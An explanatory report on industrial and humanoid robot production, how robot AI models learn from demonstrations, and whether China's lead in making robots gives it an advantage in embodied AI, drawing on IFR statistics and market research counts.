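# Robot manufacturing and robot training data: which countries lead, and whether the lead carries over to AI

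## The claim that making robots gives an advantage in AI

An industrial robot is a programmable arm or similar machine that does factory work such as welding or moving parts. A humanoid robot has a head, a torso and arms, and stands on legs or, in some counts, on wheels. Over the last five years, factories in China installed more industrial robots than factories in all other countries combined, according to *Embodied AI*, a report from MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Chinese companies also shipped about eight in ten of the world's humanoid robots in 2025, according to *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Many officials, investors and researchers infer that China will lead in embodied AI, meaning AI that perceives, decides and acts through a physical body. Their reasoning is that robots produce recordings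 as they move and AI for robots learns from such recordings, so the country with the most robots should end up with the best AI.

### Programmed arms and robots that learn

Most of the robots in Chinese factories do not learn. MERICS describes them as fixed, single-purpose machines. An engineer specifies a sequence of positions, and the arm repeats it for every part. This works very well on a car line, which brings each car body to the same spot. Reuters reported that more than 700 industrial robots weld, rivet and glue bodies at the Beijing car plant of the electronics company Xiaomi. The investigation also ran in the Daily Observer as *Humanoid robots aren't ready to take jobs yet* (2026). But if a part sits ten centimetres to the left, the arm will miss it unless someone has added a sensor and a rule for that case.

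Like welding arms, the humanoids that dance on Chinese television repeat preset movements. Wang Xingxing founded Unitree, a Hangzhou company that is the second-largest producer of humanoids. In an August 2025 speech, translated in Geopolitechs' *Current Robot's Embodied AI Remain Inadequate*, he said the dancing robots can learn any motion but then run it as a fixed sequence that nobody can adjust or interrupt. MERICS adds that in many promotional videos, a person is steering the robot remotely (teleoperation).

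A robot that learns uses a robot model, a neural network that turns camera images, other sensor readings and an instruction into movements. The network computes each movement from what the cameras show at that moment, without positions specified in advance, so it can in principle follow a cup that somebody has moved.

### How a robot learns to pick up a cup

China Daily (2026) reported that one of the largest crowds at a 2026 technology fair in Fuzhou gathered around a worker in a virtual reality headset who was teaching a robot to pick up a paper cup. The worker was producing demonstrations, each a recording of what the robot saw and how it moved as it performed the task once.

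A worker steers a robot arm to a cup, closes the gripper and lifts. Cameras film the scene while a computer logs the position of every joint. The laboratory set-up in *Learning Bimanual Manipulation via Action Chunking and Inter-Arm Coordination with Transformers* (2025) stores both 50 times a second, so a ten-second pick-up yields 500 pairs of images and joint positions. Someone labels the recording with a sentence, "pick up the cup". The worker then repeats the task with the cup in a different place, and again with a different cup.

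Training uses those pairs. The network receives the images from one moment, together with the sentence, and outputs a movement. The computer then adjusts the network's weights slightly to bring that movement closer to the one the worker made. It repeats this many times for every moment of every demonstration.

A language model can produce robot movements in the same way as it produces words if the movements are written as text. In *RT-2*, a Google DeepMind paper, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) divided each component of a movement into 256 steps and wrote it as a whole number. Three numbers give the gripper's shift, three its rotation and one its opening, and a last one marks whether the task is finished. The team started from models that had already learned from images and text on the web, so they could recognise a cup and read an instruction before they were trained to move an arm.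 The team then trained them on web data and robot demonstrations together. They called the result a vision-language-action model, and many later robot models follow the same pattern.

Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs are Native Action Models*, write movements in centimetres and degrees instead, and state the training rule as a formula. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

L = −Σₖ log p(y*ₖ | y*₍<ₖ₎, I, G, l)

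Here y*ₖ is the k-th symbol of the worker's movement, and y*₍<ₖ₎ is the symbols before it. I is the camera images, l the instruction, and G a description of the arm's axes and its distance from the nearest surface. The model assigns probability p to the correct symbol. L would be zero if the model gave probability 1 to every symbol in the worker's movement, and each symbol to which it gives a low probability adds to L.

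Once trained, the model runs in a loop, taking in images, outputting a movement, then taking in new images to choose the next one. The largest version of RT-2 did this one to three times a second. Errors build up along the way. If the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left, the model receives images unlike any in the demonstrations, its next movement is a little worse, and eventually the fingers close beside the cup. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* by training the model on short sequences of movements. Their two-armed robot learned six difficult tasks, including opening a condiment cup, with 80 to 90% success from ten minutes of demonstrations.

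Ten minutes of recording can therefore be enough for one task on one table, but the skill does not transfer far beyond that table. Researchers and executives told Reuters that a robot may do a job correctly at the workstation where it trained but fail when the lighting, the angle or the object changes. RT-2 could put an object next to a particular number or icon, even though none of its demonstrations contained that instruction, because it had learned about numbers and icons from the web. But Brohan and colleagues found that its physical skills stayed within the range of the robot data, which 13 robots had recorded over 17 months in an office kitchen. Developers who want a robot to work in any kitchen therefore look for recordings from many kitchens.

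### Why developers call data the bottleneck

Chatbots learned from text that people had already written for other purposes. No comparable store of movements exists. A recipe may include an instruction to pick up a cup, but not the angle of the elbow or the force at which a paper cup buckles. Yi and colleagues list what demonstrations have to teach besides the task itself: which axes a movement refers to, how many centimetres a distance in the image represents, and how the joints of the particular arm move its gripper. *Teach and Grow* (2026) states that such evidence "does not exist until a robot or simulator is run".

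Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimates in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest set of robot demonstrations reported at the time held about one year's worth. The analyst Poe Zhao, citing industry estimates, told Reuters that the sector has roughly 500,000 hours of high-quality data and needs 100 million, 200 times as much. Both estimates are rough, because Goldberg's depends on converting words and pictures into reading time, and nobody has shown that a general-purpose robot needs as much data as a chatbot, or needs 100 million hours. Still, they help explain why companies pay people to steer robots all day.

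GPT-6 Astra, a general AI model that OpenAI released in September 2026, can move a robot's arm itself. Until then, most developers also assumed that such models could plan a robot's task but not carry out the movements. On RoboDojo, a simulated test of two-armed tasks, Astra scored 28.97 against 24.90 for the best of 40 published robot models, according to *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026). On the test's precision tasks, Astra scored 12.65 against 24.82 for that model.

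Results on physical arms are more modest but improving fast. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general models on six tasks with a real robot, allowing 40 movements per attempt. The best earned 45 to 48% of the available points, mostly for partial progress, but the record score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), Astra succeeded in 40% of the real-world trials run without any demonstration. It was reliable at basic pick-and-place but poor at precise alignment and safe grasps. Perception seems to matter most, since *Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found that performance depends mainly on how accurately the model locates its target in space.

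Robot data has still kept some of its value. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that on ten tasks selected from RoboDojo, Astra alone scored 37.81 and π0.5, a leading robot-trained model, scored 24.43. When Astra corrected the movements that π0.5 proposed, the pair scored 62.60, with 85.6% of the steps still coming from π0.5. Yi and colleagues give a rough measure of how many demonstrations a general model can replace. Asked to put a banana on a plate, their general model succeeded 66.7% of the time with no demonstrations, while π0.5 succeeded 30% of the time after ten demonstrations and 80% after thirty.

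### Who holds the claim, and who doubts it

Robert Wu, a Shanghai technology investor who runs the research firm Baiguan, told Reuters that better models need data, and "to get data, you need a massive installed hardware base". By this reasoning, even overproduction of humanoids is useful. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney makes a similar argument: "Embodied intelligence improves by doing", so the more tasks robots perform in messy real settings, the better the next model becomes (Zhang, 2026). Companies have adopted the idea as strategy. Executives and analysts interviewed by Reuters for The Business Times' *China's robot makers have mastered the moves* (2026) said that American companies lead in some advanced robot AI, and that Chinese developers hope manufacturing strength and access to real-world data will help them catch up. Many of the people who make this case also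 sell robots or invest in the companies that do.

One doubter is Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, who sells more robots than almost anyone. "People are paying too much attention to foundational data", he said in August 2025, according to KrASIA's *Unitree's founder disputes VLA consensus, backs video-trained models for robotics*. He argued that the hardware was already good enough and that model design was holding robots back. A month later he softened this, telling an audience that data and models were both core problems, as Zhang (2025) reported in the technology outlet TMTPost. In December, Lang Xianpeng, who heads autonomous driving at the carmaker Li Auto, replied to Wang that the deciding factor is large-scale real-world data, not model design, according to Pandaily's *Li Auto SVP Responds to Unitree Founder's Criticism of VLA Model* (2025).

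Wang changed his position again after Astra's release. In October 2026 he said that his biggest past mistake had been not believing in AI enough, and predicted that GPT-7 might solve embodied AI outright. Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), a Chinese account of the 50 days after the release, reports these remarks. If Wang is right, the decisive advance would come from a company that builds chatbots.

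Other critics accept that data matters but doubt that today's robots will supply it. Tang Wenbin, who runs the robotics venture Yuanli Lingji, said "the robots' IQ is too low" and described much of their supposed work as "dancing disguised as working". Poe Zhao does not expect money or production volume to close the data gap quickly.

### The argument in five premises

Robert Wu's remark joins robots to data and data to models in a single sentence. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

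1. One country leads in making robots.
2. That lead gives the country more usable training data than others have, "usable" meaning good enough to train on.
3. More of this data makes better robot AI.
4. No other kind of data does as well.
5. The country can keep its lead.

If all five premises are true, the country will lead in AI for physical tasks and keep leading. If any one is false, the argument fails. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. The conclusion might still be true for other reasons. For instance, cheap robots and nearby suppliers let engineers redesign a machine more often, which would help a country's robot industry even if its robots recorded no data.

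Wang and Lang disagree about whether more data makes better AI. Astra's results bear on whether general text and images can substitute for recordings from robots. People who argue that the lead will last usually have in mind a self-reinforcing loop, in which more robots at work produce more data, the data improves the models, and better models lead to more robots at work. Goldberg argues that the robot-taxi company Waymo and the package-sorting company Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, already have such a loop.

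### Two countries

A country that makes robots does not necessarily collect the training data they produce. Suppose country A makes every robot in the world, 1,000 a year, and sells 500 of them to country B. Companies in B put theirs into kitchens and warehouses, where people steer them through real jobs for four hours a day, 250 days a year, and record everything. The 500 robots that stay in A are used only for dance performances at trade fairs. In a year, B would record 500,000 hours of robots doing real jobs, and A would record none.

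After one year, B has 500,000 hours of recordings, as much as Poe Zhao's estimate for the whole sector today. A has recordings of 500 robots doing the same dance, which would teach a model nothing about cups. A's maker share (the part of world shipments that its companies make) is 100% and its buyer share (the part that its customers buy) is 50%, but its share of the useful data is about zero.

Sending A's robots to work in factories would add less training data than one might expect. Goldberg notes that industry saves little of the data its robots produce, partly because a machine that welds the same seam all day generates almost no variety. B also has less usable data than its total suggests. At a training centre in Liuzhou, in southern China, Reuters learned that an experienced trainer might get one usable movement in 50 attempts and a novice one in 300. If one hour in 50 were usable,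 B would have 10,000 usable hours.

A could still get the recordings by requiring buyers, in its sales contracts, to send them to the maker, by paying B for them, or by refusing to sell B more robots until B agreed to share. Each of these takes a separate decision by a company or a government, and B might refuse.

Countries combine the roles of making robots, buying them and recording data with them. China does all three, and by the end of June 2026 it had opened more than 70 training grounds for recording data, Xinhua reported. In individual cases, though, a robot's maker and its user can still be different. The humanoid maker UBTech won an $18 million tender to equip the Liuzhou centre, and the centre hopes to sell the resulting data to factories. At RoboCup 2026 in South Korea, an international tournament where robots play football, almost all the teams that used to bring their own machines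 played with Chinese ones.

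## What it means to lead in industrial robots

A country can lead in industrial robots by installing the most each year, having the most in use, having the most per worker, making and exporting the most, or making the ones that demanding factories choose. China is far ahead in yearly installations and in robots in use, and its companies now make about as many robots as Japan's, or slightly more. But it ranks only 22nd in robots per worker, and foreign brands still supply most of the robot arms in its car plants.

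### Robots bought and robots at work

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an association whose members include robot makers, surveys the industry every year. Factories worldwide installed 603,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, and 354,000 of them (59%) went to China, according to *China installs 59% of new factory robots as EU installations fall 11%* (Popa, 2026). The table's installation figures for each country come from the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026). Its figures for robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, come from the IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* (April 2026).

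| | Installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Robot density, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 166 |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% | 307 |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 446 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,220 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 449 |
| World | 603,000 | +11% | 132 |

China installed about nine robots for every one installed in the United States. It has been the largest market since 2013, according to *World Robotics 2025*, the IFR's statistical yearbook (Müller, 2025). The IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by 5 to 10% a year until 2029, Xinhua reported in *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The IFR also forecasts 806,000 installations worldwide in 2029. These forecasts imply a Chinese share of 53 to 64% that year, so the IFR does not expect other countries to catch up soon.

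The operational stock, meaning the number of robots at work at the end of a year, reached 5 million worldwide in 2025. At the end of 2024, Müller put China's stock at 2,027,190 robots, 43% of the world total, and Japan's at 450,530. The United States had about 400,000 and South Korea 392,000, according to TechNode's *China installed nearly 300,000 industrial robots in 2024* (2025).

These totals are estimates, except for Japan's, which its national robot association reports. The IFR adds up the installations of the last 12 years and assumes that every robot lasts exactly that long. Müller concedes that the cheap robots of recent years may last less than five years. If Chinese factories have bought many of those, the official figure for China is too high. But China would have the largest fleet even if it had scrapped every robot older than three years, because its factories installed about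 925,000 from 2023 to 2025, twice Japan's entire stock.

### Why China fell from third to 22nd in robots per worker

In November 2024 the IFR announced that China had overtaken Germany and Japan in robot density, ranking third in the world with 470 robots per 10,000 employees in 2023. Seventeen months later it put China's density at 166 for 2024. China's robot stock grew by 15% from 2023 to 2024, so the drop had to come from the number of workers used in the calculation.

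Dividing the 2023 stock of 1,755,132 robots by the old density of 470 per 10,000 workers gives a workforce of about 37 million. Takayuki Ito, then the IFR's president, gave the same approximate figure for manufacturing workers in the IFR's *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density*. *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, a Substack essay by ameliakmichael, argues that the figure came from a line in China's statistical yearbook for "urban non-private units", which had 35.8 million manufacturing employees in 2023. That category dates from the planned economy and leaves out private companies and rural ones. China's 2023 census found 105 million manufacturing employees at employers of all kinds, plus 18 million self-employed people.

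Using 105 million workers, the essay calculated a density of 167 robots per 10,000 workers for 2023. The IFR's revised figure of 166 doesn't confirm this estimate, because it is for 2024, when China had more robots. That figure and the 2024 stock of 2,027,190 robots imply about 122 million workers, close to the combined total of census employees and the self-employed (123 million). The IFR therefore probably added the self-employed, although it attributes the revision only to updated Chinese labour data. Without them, China's density in 2024 would be about 193, still well below the American 307.

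The correction also changed the figures for whole continents. In the September 2025 yearbook, Müller gave Asia a density of 204, above Europe's 148. In April 2026 the IFR gave Asia 131, against 267 in Western Europe and 204 in North America. *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre, 2026) quotes a post by Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International, who wrote that the new data would change how people in the field judge China's strength in robots. Jeff Burnstein, president of the American automation association A3, expected China to advance quickly if it kept buying robots at its present pace. But to match Germany's density with its 122 million workers, China would need about 5.5 million robots, more than the whole world has now.

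South Korea's robot density calls for similar caution. It rose 21%, from 1,012 in 2023 to 1,220 in 2024, while the country's stock of robots rose only 2.9%, according to the Japan Robot Association (JARA) table *Operational stock of industrial robots at year-end in selected countries*. Together, these figures would mean that Korean manufacturing lost about 550,000 of its 3.8 million workers in a year. A revised count of workers is a likelier explanation, since Müller warns that employment data arrives late and that the IFR often has to use preliminary numbers. South Korea's lead is large enough that it would rank first under either explanation.

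Robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 employees, is a good guide to how far a country has automated its factories. The total number of robots matters more for how much data they could record. Singapore has the second-highest density in the world, at 818, but it has fewer than 40,000 robots.

### Who makes them

Chinese companies supplied 195,000 of the 354,000 robots that China installed in 2025, or 55%. Their share of the home market stayed around 28% for a decade, then rose to 47% in 2023, according to the IFR's *Record 1.7 million Robots Working in China's Factories* (2024). It reached 57% in 2024.

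Roughly half of the fall in the Chinese share from 57% to 55% came from lower robot purchases by two industries that buy mainly from Chinese makers. In 2024 Chinese makers supplied all 5,700 robots installed in China's textile, leather and clothing industry and 80% of the 8,900 installed in food and drink, the IFR reported in *中国工厂机器人数量突破 200 万台，创世界纪录* (2025). In 2025 installations fell by 92% in textiles and 37% in food, Popa reported. If both industries had bought as many robots as in 2024, from the same mix of suppliers, the Chinese share would have been about 56%.

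The other big shifts in demand nearly cancel out in their effect on the Chinese share. Car makers, which got only 22% of their robots from Chinese brands in 2023, bought 38% more robots in 2025. Metal and machinery companies, which got 85% from Chinese brands in 2023, bought 44% more. Foreign suppliers' sales in China grew by 27%, nearly twice as fast as those of Chinese brands, so Chinese makers will not necessarily keep gaining share at home.

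Chinese makers' domestic sales alone accounted for 24% of world robot installations in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 32% in 2025. This is consistent with unpublished IFR data obtained by the New York Times, which, according to TechNode, showed China's share of world production rising from a quarter in 2023 to a third in 2024 and passing Japan's for the first time. In April 2026, however, the IFR still called Japan the world's "predominant robot manufacturing country".

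Japan makes far more robots than it uses. Members of the Japan Robot Association (JARA) produced 51,797 robots worth 228.6 billion yen in the last quarter of 2025, 21% more units than a year earlier. Based on the shares in JARA's *マニピュレータ、ロボット統計 受注・生産・出荷（用途別）実績*, they exported about 84% of what they shipped. At that rate of production, they would make about 207,000 robots a year, nearly six times the number Japanese factories installed in 2025 and about as many as the 195,000 that Chinese makers sold in China. This annual figure is a rough estimate because it assumes that one strong quarter would be repeated all year.

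China's exports of industrial robots rose by 48.7% in 2025 and exceeded its imports for the first time, Jiang reported in *Chinese robot makers push overseas as China becomes net exporter* (Jiemian News). From January to November, China exported $1.50 billion worth of industrial robots and imported $1.25 billion worth, according to *中国工业机器人贸易月度监测报告* (2026), a trade monitor from 对外经济贸易大学数字经济实验室, a university laboratory in Beijing. Vietnam, Thailand and India were the largest customers. Many of these sales began when Chinese manufacturers moved production abroad and took their suppliers along. Sun Kun, sales director of the Shanghai robot maker STEP Electric, told Jiang that the company had mainly expanded overseas by following its clients.

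Customs figures count robots regardless of brand, so they include those that foreign companies build in China. The exports are also modest compared with the world market, which the IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values at a record $16.7 billion.

### The expensive end of the market

China's robot imports are a rough guide to what its own makers cannot yet supply. Japan accounted for 67% of them by value in the first eleven months of 2025, and its sales to China grew by 31%. The ratio of imports to exports was highest for robots that move material inside chip factories, with $385.5 million imported and $46.4 million exported.

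The general-purpose machine at this end of the market is the six-axis arm, whose six joints let it bring a tool to a point from almost any angle. Jiang puts sales of mid-range and high-end six-axis arms at around 200,000 a year and writes that Chinese brands hold only a small share. Sun said Chinese makers had largely caught up with foreign rivals in performance, but Sun also sells Chinese robots. Zhu Shishui, who runs the robotics division of the research firm MIR, expected acceptance of Chinese robots in Europe and the United States to take time because many customers there had relied on brands such as ABB for decades. This suggests that the remaining gap is partly one of reputation, which a cheaper or better arm would not close at once.

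Four companies have long dominated the world market: ABB of Switzerland, KUKA of Germany, and Fanuc and Yaskawa of Japan. The Chinese appliance maker Midea has owned KUKA since 2017, and in October 2025 ABB agreed to sell its robotics business to the Japanese investment group SoftBank. A ranking by owner would therefore count KUKA's robots as Chinese and, once the sale is complete, ABB's as Japanese. Europe would then have none of the four, although it would still have KUKA's and ABB's engineers and many of their factories.

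### Why China's official output is so much larger

China's National Bureau of Statistics reports in *Industrial Production Operation in December 2025* that factories in China made 773,074 industrial robots in 2025. That is about four times the 195,000 that Chinese makers installed at home, and more than the 603,000 that the IFR counted worldwide. The two organisations must be measuring different things, unless at least 170,000 of the robots made in China that year went unsold.

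Part of the gap comes from how the two sources classify foreign companies' robots. The bureau counts robots made in China, including those made by foreign-funded companies, while the IFR counts robots that foreign companies build in China as foreign. But even if every robot installed in China in 2025 had been built there, that would account for 354,000 of the 773,000.

Exports account for some more of the official output. The average industrial robot installed in 2024 cost about $31,000 (the value of the world market divided by the number of units). At that price, China's exports of $1.50 billion would be about 49,000 robots. Chinese robots are cheaper than average, but even at $10,000 each, exports would be 150,000 robots. That would leave about 270,000 unexplained, a third of the official output.

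Definitions probably account for much of the rest. The IFR leaves out machines that do only one job as part of another machine, such as loading a machine tool or placing components on a circuit board, and it counts wheeled warehouse robots as service robots. The bureau's release doesn't define an industrial robot, so its total may well include some of these machines. According to Müller, China's robot industry alliance, which supplies much of the IFR's Chinese data, can by law report only its members' figures. The IFR invites other makers to report directly and believes it covers almost all of the market, but it could be missing small Chinese companies. Nobody has published an estimate of how large any of these effects is.

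The bureau's total for 2024 was 556,369, according to DBnomics' *Industrial Robots*, a copy of the official series, so the rise to 773,074 would be 39%. The bureau reports 28% because it surveys only companies with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, a set that changes every year, and it calculates growth on as comparable a set as it can. Output in the first four months of 2026 was 25.7% higher than a year before, CGTN (2026) reported. These figures are useful for following China's industry over time, but comparing them with other countries' IFR totals would overstate China's lead several times over.

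### What the machines do

The IFR defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable arm or similar device that can be adapted to different jobs and moves along at least three axes. "Automatically controlled" means that the robot carries out a stored set of instructions for its movements. Müller notes that the statistics exclude devices that work only when a person controls their movements with a joystick or buttons. Many of the robots that developers steer by hand to record demonstrations would therefore not appear in the 5 million.

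The federation sorts the rest by the work they do, including lifting parts in and out of presses, welding, painting, applying glue, cutting, polishing, driving screws, stacking boxes on pallets and carrying wafers through clean rooms. In 2024 the electronics industry bought 24% of the world's new robots, the car industry 23%, and metal and machinery companies 16%. China's pattern in 2025 was similar. Electronics companies installed 96,400 robots, car makers 78,900, and metal and machinery companies 78,700, together 72% of the total.

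In *China Makes “AI-Powered Robots” Core of National Strategy*, the IFR expects that AI will take another five to ten years to be widely adopted in traditional industrial robots, so most robots in use today probably still follow fixed programs. The statistics cannot confirm this, because they count a welding arm that repeats one path the same way as an arm that runs an AI model.

A large home market helps a country's robot companies in other ways. China's battery and solar factories were the first to automate on a large scale, and according to Jiang this gave local makers extensive experience and helped keep their costs down. Some of those makers, including STEP, are now trying to build robots that learn. Working with the battery plants taught them to build, install and repair arms cheaply, but training a robot model also requires recordings of varied tasks. A small number of robots can record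 enough to start with. The robot recordings behind RT-2 came from 13 robots, about as many industrial robots as Chinese factories installed every 20 minutes in 2025.

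## How many humanoid robots are made, by whom and for whom

Companies shipped between 13,000 and 20,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, far fewer than the 354,000 industrial robots that Chinese factories alone installed that year. Humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 were about four to five times as high as a year earlier. Chinese companies made at least 95% of those robots, and Chinese customers bought roughly 80%. Most of the robots work on stages, in classrooms and laboratories, or at sites that record training data, and Chinese public bodies pay for a large part of them.

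### Why the counts differ

Five organisations have published totals for humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, and the highest is more than twice the lowest. Three are market research firms. Smart Analytics Global (SAG), based in California, counted about 19,100, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000. IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). The other two are Chinese industry bodies, which reported higher totals even though they counted only Chinese makers. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance counted over 30,000, ChinaTechNews (2026) reported. The China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 counted more than 40,000, according to Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid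 robot shipments top 40,000 units*.

The three research firms also estimate individual makers' shipments. SAG's volumes for the three smaller makers below are its total multiplied by its percentages, which come from 钛媒体's *上半年中国人形机器人出货量全球占比超97%*. IDC's figures for AgiBot, Unitree and the Chinese share come from Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026).

| First half of 2026 | SAG | Counterpoint | IDC |
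|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot (Shanghai) | 8,400 | 9,700 | 8,600 |
| Unitree (Hangzhou) | 5,900 | over 7,000 | about 5,000 |
| Galbot | about 950 | over 1,100 | no figure |
| UBTech | about 750 | about 1,000 | no figure |
| Leju | about 550 | 650 | no figure |
| All other makers | about 2,500 | about 3,100 | about 11,000, including the three above |
| World total | 19,100 | over 22,000 | nearly 25,000 |
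| Made by Chinese companies | over 97% | no figure | 95% |
| Bought by Chinese customers | over 85% | no figure | 77.9% |

IDC has the highest total of the three but the lowest combined figure for AgiBot and Unitree, 13,600. Its total is higher only because it counts about 11,000 robots from other companies, compared with 4,800 in SAG's count and 5,800 in Counterpoint's.

Small, cheap models probably explain much of this difference. IDC's category covers machines in a "human-like or semi-human form", typically with a torso, a head and two arms, according to *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (Tarre, 2026). IT之家 reported that in the first half of 2026 companies began selling small humanoids to households through online shops, for teaching children and keeping people company. The firms' growth rates imply that IDC's count for the first half of 2025 was the lowest of the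 three, at about 4,700, against 5,100 for SAG and 5,600 for Counterpoint. The robots that only IDC counts therefore seem to have reached the market within the last year, which fits this explanation.

Wheeled bases explain less of the difference between the counts. Galbot's pharmacy robot has a head, arms and torso but rolls on wheels, and both SAG and Counterpoint rank Galbot third. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) treats wheeled humanoids as a category of their own. A count of only robots with legs would be lower than any of the three.

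Size also changes the ranking. IDC counts a humanoid as full-size if it is at least 1.5 metres tall, according to 张's *IDC报告:2025年全球人形机器人出货量激增508%,智元领跑五大应用场景*. Of the 5,200 humanoids AgiBot shipped in 2025, only 1,300 were full-size, according to CGTN's *IDC report* (2026). UBTech shipped 1,079 full-size humanoids, so the two companies were close in this category.

Some figures describe robots built and others robots delivered. Gan Xiaobin, an official at China's industry ministry, said in July that the country expected to build more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, according to the Reuters investigation reprinted by Daily Observer. SAG expects worldwide shipments of about 60,000 for the year. AgiBot, at least, seems to deliver nearly everything it builds. It had produced a total of 20,000 humanoids by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid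 revenue growth* (2026). Subtracting its shipments for 2025 and the first half of 2026 leaves 5,000 to 6,500 robots, about what a company of its size would ship in the third quarter.

The two Chinese industry bodies' totals are harder to believe. AgiBot itself quotes Counterpoint's figure of 9,700. If AgiBot and Unitree together shipped the 16,700 robots Counterpoint estimates, the Committee's total leaves more than 23,000 for China's other makers, four times Counterpoint's figure for all makers worldwide except AgiBot and Unitree. The Committee may have used a very wide definition or included robots built but not delivered. Tao and Zhang do not report how it defined a humanoid or a shipment. A range of 19,000 to 25,000 is safer.

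Estimates for the whole of 2025 also differ. *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) reports that the research group Omdia counted roughly 13,000 humanoids. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a total of 16,000, but for robots installed, not shipped. IDC counted about 18,000 and the bank BofA about 20,000. MERICS wrote that China produced 12,800, about 90% of the world total, which implies some 14,200 worldwide. Omdia, Counterpoint and IDC all put AgiBot at between 5,000 and 5,200, so, as in 2026, the firms disagree mainly about the other manufacturers.

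### Made in China and bought in China

Chinese customers bought about 78% of the humanoid robots shipped worldwide, and Chinese vendors supplied 95%, according to Koetsier's report on IDC data. IT之家, reporting the same data, puts the Chinese market's share at 77.9%, or just over 19,000 robots. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) instead reports that China "shipped" the 19,000, which understates Chinese vendors' share.

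Xinhua's figures for 2025 probably reflect a similar mix-up, between where robots are made and where they are installed. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) put China's annual shipments at 14,400 and its share of world production at 80%. But 14,400 is exactly 80% of IDC's world total of 18,000, and IDC put Chinese makers' share that year at 95%. Counterpoint found that more than 80% of the humanoids installed in 2025 were in China, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026), so Xinhua's 80% fits the share installed in China better than the share made there. Other estimates of Chinese makers' share in 2025 start at about 85%, a Barclays figure reported in Chan's *China builds 85% of the world’s humanoids robots for cheap at scale* (2026).

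The gap between the two shares gives a rough estimate of exports. If Chinese customers bought only Chinese humanoids, Chinese companies exported about 4,200 robots in the first half of 2026 by IDC's figures, or about 2,300 by SAG's. By both estimates, about four in five humanoids bought outside China were Chinese. If foreign buyers keep the recordings those robots make, Chinese developers would need an agreement to use them.

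Exports may slow because in July the Trump administration banned imports of new Chinese humanoid models, although those that American regulators had authorised can still be sold. Most exports could go elsewhere, but the ban closes a large market to new designs.

### The makers

AgiBot is the largest maker of humanoid robots. IDC, Counterpoint and Omdia already ranked it first for 2025, though SAG still had Unitree ahead in the first half of that year. AgiBot sells three product lines, including the small X2, which is popular with Chinese companies that rent out robots for performances, and the G2, which works in factories that make electronics and car parts. Its revenue was close to 2 billion yuan ($300 million) in the first half of 2026, nearly double its 1.05 billion for all of 2025, Global Times reported. Unitree's best seller is the G1, which it sells mostly to researchers and schools.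 Unitree's revenue was 1.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, 56% more than a year before, and its profit was 387 million. Its humanoid shipments grew 170% in the first half of 2026, according to SAG. Revenue grew far more slowly than shipments because Unitree also sells robot dogs and its humanoids are cheap.

UBTech sells mainly to car and electronics manufacturers and has raised its 2026 target for its Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000. Several data collection centres use Leju's Kuavo robots.

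No company outside China ships nearly as many humanoids as the largest Chinese makers. Chan reported Omdia's estimate that the American companies Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025. All the makers outside China together shipped fewer than 600 in the first half of 2026 by SAG's count, and about 1,200 by IDC's. None of the five largest makers is Japanese or South Korean. South Korea has humanoid makers, such as AeiROBOT, and Japan is a leading maker of industrial robots, but neither country sells many humanoids. Tesla doesn't yet sell its Optimus robot to the public, so a count of sales would miss any that it uses in its own factories.

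The newest figures, from December, show growth speeding up. Counterpoint counted over 16,000 shipments in the third quarter, up from an average of about 11,000 in the first two, and over 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Forecasters have had to raise their estimates. Morgan Stanley began the year expecting 14,000 shipments in China, doubled that to 28,000 and in June raised it to 50,000, as Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026) reported. IDC has raised its forecast for 2030 by about half, to more than 750,000. Reaching Counterpoint's August forecast of more than 50,000 shipments worldwide this year would now take only 12,000 in the last quarter, fewer than in the third.

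### What customers buy them for

IDC found that research and education, performances, and government data collection centres accounted for 69% of shipments in the first half of 2026, down from 83.8% in 2025. Counterpoint's breakdown is similar, with entertainment, performance, data production and research at a little over 60%, guiding and serving the public at about 19%, manufacturing at 13%, and warehouses and logistics at 5%.

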